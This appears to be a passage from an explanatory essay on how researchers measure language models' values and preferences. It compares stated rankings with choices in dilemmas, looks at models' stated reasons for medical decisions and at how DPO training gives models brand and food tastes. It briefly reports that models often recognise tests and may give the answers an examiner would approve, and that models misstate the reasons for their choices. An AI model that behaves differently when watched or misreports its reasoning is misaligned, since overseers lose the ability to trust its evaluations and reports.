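Gu and colleagues left Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general questions. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the treatment of neutral answers can greatly affect the result. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. One ranking came from asking which of two values mattered more, and the other from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

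ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n)

Here *n* is the number of values, and ρ (rho) is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a value every time, ρ was about 0.2, so a value's positions in the two rankings typically differed by about six places. The researchers then let it answer "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing values, and ignored those answers. ρ rose to about 0.7, and the typical difference fell to less than four places.

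But when models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because they made so few definite choices that there was little to rank. A low correlation may therefore mean that a model has no settled ranking to describe, rather than that it has misdescribed its values. Our coffee drinker may not have a settled ranking either, because whether she cares more about being alert or about having time to herself might depend on the shift ahead.

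The researchers also gave each model its own stated ranking before presenting the dilemmas. This didn't reliably make the models' choices match their rankings, and the Claude models' choices moved further from theirs.

In both studies, even the specific choices were answers to made-up stories and had no real consequences. Models also often identify a scenario as a possible test, and may then choose what an examiner would be likely to approve of. So even if a model's principles and choices match in an experiment, they may not match in ordinary use.

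### The reasons models give

Models can also be wrong about why they made a particular choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients stick to the treatment. They used 400 problems on each subject to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute:

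log odds of choosing A = constant + sum of (weight × A's lead on that attribute)

Suppose the weights are 1.5 for safety and 1 for efficacy, and the constant is 0. If drug A is one level better than drug B on safety but two levels worse on efficacy, the log odds of choosing A are 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the model chooses A 38 per cent of the time. It chooses B the rest of the time, mainly because B is more effective.

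The weights correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of choices in new problems. The attribute that the models named as most important to each choice had the largest estimated effect only 61.0 per cent of the time. In some of the mismatches, the leading attributes had nearly equal estimated effects. In the quarter of cases where one attribute most clearly had the largest effect, the models named a different one only 11 per cent of the time.

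Freedman and Toni then took 314 mismatches and removed the information about one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute identified by the weights changed the choice in 59 per cent of cases, while removing the one the model named changed it in 36 per cent. The weights were therefore a better guide to these choices than the models' explanations, though the stated reasons had some relevance.

### Missed illnesses and false alarms

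If a doctor sends a patient home, she may think that illness is unlikely, or she may not worry enough about missing it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried to separate beliefs from preferences in models' medical decisions. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition. Separately, they asked it to diagnose the patient as ill or healthy, or to defer the decision. If *p* is the probability of illness, the expected costs are:

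| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ill | (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm |
| Healthy | *p* × cost of a missed illness |
| Defer | cost of deferring |

Suppose the penalty is 4 for a missed illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring. The best decision is "healthy" if the probability of illness is below 12.5 per cent, "ill" if it is above 50 per cent, and to defer in between. Yamin and colleagues inferred the penalties that best explained the models' decisions, and also asked the models what penalties they would use.

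The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models' reported costs agreed with 24 to 60 per cent of their decisions, and the estimated costs agreed with 61 to 82 per cent. The estimated costs had an advantage because they were fitted to those same decisions, although the researchers had only three numbers to adjust. In some conditions, some models deferred almost every time, and any set of costs with a low enough cost for deferring would fit those decisions. For Llama, the estimated costs agreed with 61.3 per cent of decisions, barely more than the 60.4 per cent for the costs it reported for particular patients.

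When the researchers told the models which costs to use, the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but some moved too little or too far, and a minority moved the wrong way. Telling a model the true probability of illness was meant to correct its beliefs, but it also changed the model's apparent preferences. The model became less willing to defer, as if the cost of deferring had risen.

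Despite these results, models' choices may still follow a stable pattern. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated models' preferences from 15 standard tests and from three games in which players' interests conflict with those of the group. The test preferences did not consistently predict how the models played, but a description fitted to a model's choices in one game helped predict its choices in the others. A model's choices seem to predict its other choices better when the situations are alike.

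### From ketchup to pesto

A language model gets its preferences from training. In the first stage, pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, most of it written by people. It learns what people tend to say and recommend. Developers then fine-tune it, usually starting with examples of good answers.

Next, they often use pairs of answers, one of which a person or another model has judged to be better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), gives each answer

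score = constant × ln(its probability now ÷ its probability before this stage)

and adjusts the model so that the better answer tends to score higher. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry model, so developers train preferences with the same formula that researchers use to measure them.

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, studied when models acquire their preferences between brands. Most of 102 models named Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but they tended to choose Brooks when asked to recommend one. In 26 of 42 kinds of product, the brand the models recommended most often differed from the one they named most often. Parikh then examined three open models whose developer has released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows how likely each was to pick the usual recommendation over the best-known brand.

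| Model | After pretraining | After example answers | Change during DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points |

The pretrained models already slightly preferred the recommended brands, and DPO made the preference much stronger. Yet Parikh found almost no brand recommendations in the DPO data. In the 260,000 pairs used for OLMo 3, the better answer recommended one of these brands only three times. The models must therefore have learned something more general about what makes a good answer.

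The change extended beyond brands. When Parikh asked OLMo 3 7B to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto was 5 per cent after pretraining, 27 per cent after training on the example answers and 67 per cent after DPO. Ketchup fell from 72 to 6 per cent.

Parikh suspects that the models learned this taste from the models that judged the answers. GPT-4o judged the pairs for Tulu. Where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the one Tulu originally favoured, DPO moved Tulu towards GPT-4o's choice by about 8 points. This is suggestive, but Parikh had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that judged the pairs. The timing is also uncertain, because when OLMo 3 7B wrote out its recommendations, they changed during reinforcement learning, a later stage, and not during DPO.

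The fine-tuning by Buchanan and Foster installed a preference on purpose. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of two levels of risk aversion, β. For every pair of portfolios, they wanted the model's scores for "A" and "B" to differ by

target gap = constant × (difference in expected return − β × difference in risk)

and they trained the model to make the squared distance from this target as small as possible. One copy had a target β of 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, and the other a target of 0.0045. On portfolios that the models hadn't seen in training, the researchers estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.00456.

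The earlier choice was between a 6 per cent return with a standard deviation of 20 and a 12 per cent return with a standard deviation of 40. At a temperature of 1, the first copy should take the riskier portfolio more than 99 per cent of the time, and the second about 52 per cent. The researchers knew which preference they should find, and their method found it. But they had trained the models only to choose with certain odds, and they didn't test whether either copy would do anything else to get the portfolio it preferred.

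### Rewards and inborn drives

In a series of essays from 2022, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compared inborn drives to the reward function in reinforcement learning. He divided the brain into a part that learns during life, which includes the cortex, and a part that contains inborn drives, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The drives signal to the learning part how well things are going. On this view, bitterness and the lift from caffeine both trigger inborn signals, and our drinker's coffee habit is what the rest of her brain has learned from them. A different comparison would match pretraining to inborn tastes and fine-tuning to experience.

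Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued the same year that genes can't specify most of what people value. Genes can build a receptor for bitter compounds and connect it to the circuits for gaping, because those cells grow in predictable places. But our drinker learned the idea of time to herself from experience, and her brain stores it in its own way. Her genes have no obvious way to find that idea and attach a value to it. If she values time to herself, she must have come to value it through simpler signals and experience.

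The argument is persuasive for something as abstract as time to oneself. Genes may still influence learned values indirectly, for example by making babies pay attention to faces, so it doesn't follow that genes have little effect on what people end up valuing.

AI developers have a similar problem, because they generally can't write a value such as honesty directly into a network. They reward some answers over others and then see what the model has learned. But a judge that reads whole answers can recognise honesty and reward it, whereas a tongue can only detect chemicals, so Turner's argument applies less strongly to models than to people. Even so, a judge may teach more than the developers intended. OLMo's preference for pesto, for example, was probably unintended.

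The comparison with human drives also fails because a language model has no body to look after. The rats that had always avoided the salt lever went to it the first time they were short of salt. An ordinary language model has no bodily supply of salt or anything else that can run low. Telling the model in a prompt that it is short of salt may change its answers without making it need salt.

Inborn drives also keep operating throughout life, whereas a model's rewards end when training does. Our drinker's habit should weaken if her coffee no longer contains caffeine. But once developers have fixed a model's internal numbers, it will keep choosing pesto no matter how the meal turns out.

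Finally, a model has no inborn tastes. Before training, its internal numbers are random and it has no useful preferences. By the time it starts learning which answers are better, it has already absorbed the likes and dislikes of many writers, and the judge of those answers may be another model with a similar history. Unlike a baby's liking for sugar, a model's preference for pesto has no evolutionary history. The closest human parallel may be the preschool children who came to prefer peas or corn because the others at the table did.

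### What coherence leaves open

Developers could also train a model to be more consistent without telling it what to prefer. *Revealed Rationality* proposes giving models large numbers of invented choices and penalising contradictions. Suppose a model gives a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 50 per cent chance of no rain. Someone could bet against both at those odds and make 5p for every £1 of bets, whatever the weather. The penalty is the largest profit that anyone could guarantee this way, which is zero if the probabilities are consistent.

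The paper describes similar penalties based on GARP and on a test of whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function could explain a model's choices between risky investments. Developers could run these tests cheaply and on a huge scale because nobody has to supply correct answers.

But the paper also warns that "Coherence is not enough." A model with no penalties behaves as if it had beliefs and goals, and these could be terrible. One medical model might treat a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, and another might treat it as only a quarter as bad. Both could be perfectly consistent, so training away contradictions wouldn't help a hospital choose between them.

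The paper also recommends giving the model a role for each set of questions, such as weather forecaster, and requiring consistency only within that role. This is reasonable, because people use the same model for many different jobs. But a model could be consistent within every role and still have no values that carry over from one role to another.

### Leaving decisions to a model

Suppose a hospital wants a model to help decide which patients need a scan. The hospital should decide for itself how bad a missed illness is compared with a false alarm and tell the model, rather than ask the model how it weighs the two and rely on the answer. It should then check the model's decisions on past cases where the diagnosis is known. It should check again whenever someone rewrites the prompt, since even adding a probability can change how willing a model is to defer.

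Alternatively, the model could supply only the probability of illness, and a simple program could apply the hospital's costs. The hospital would then know which trade-off it was making, though it would still need to check that the probabilities were accurate. For a narrow decision that comes up often, such as choosing between investments, an organisation might fine-tune a model to make the trade-off it wants, as Buchanan and Foster did. In either case, someone should keep checking the real decisions, because a model that picks up signs of a test may behave differently in use.

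Zhou and Ackerman suggest that a model's objectionable rankings, such as valuing some nationalities above others, are not necessarily a safety concern, because they don't motivate the model. This is some reassurance about a model that might secretly work towards its own ends, but less about one whose job is to choose. If a model decides who gets help first, a biased ranking can do harm without any extra effort from the model.

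### Preferences and welfare

Zhou and Ackerman found that a model can rank outcomes very consistently without doing any more to bring about the ones it ranks highest. This weakens the argument that a model with preferences is better off when it gets what it prefers. They also suggest that the model may lack the feelings that would accompany such preferences in people.

A model's lack of effort to get something is only weak evidence that it feels nothing. Rats without dopamine made no effort to get sugar but still licked their lips when they tasted it, which suggests that liking can survive without wanting. The experiment is not evidence that models have feelings, either.

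Choices are an especially poor guide to a model's welfare because developers can train it to choose almost anything. A company could train a model to prefer long, tedious tasks to short ones, and the model might then pick the long ones every time. These choices would be good evidence that the training had worked, but not that the tasks were good for the model.
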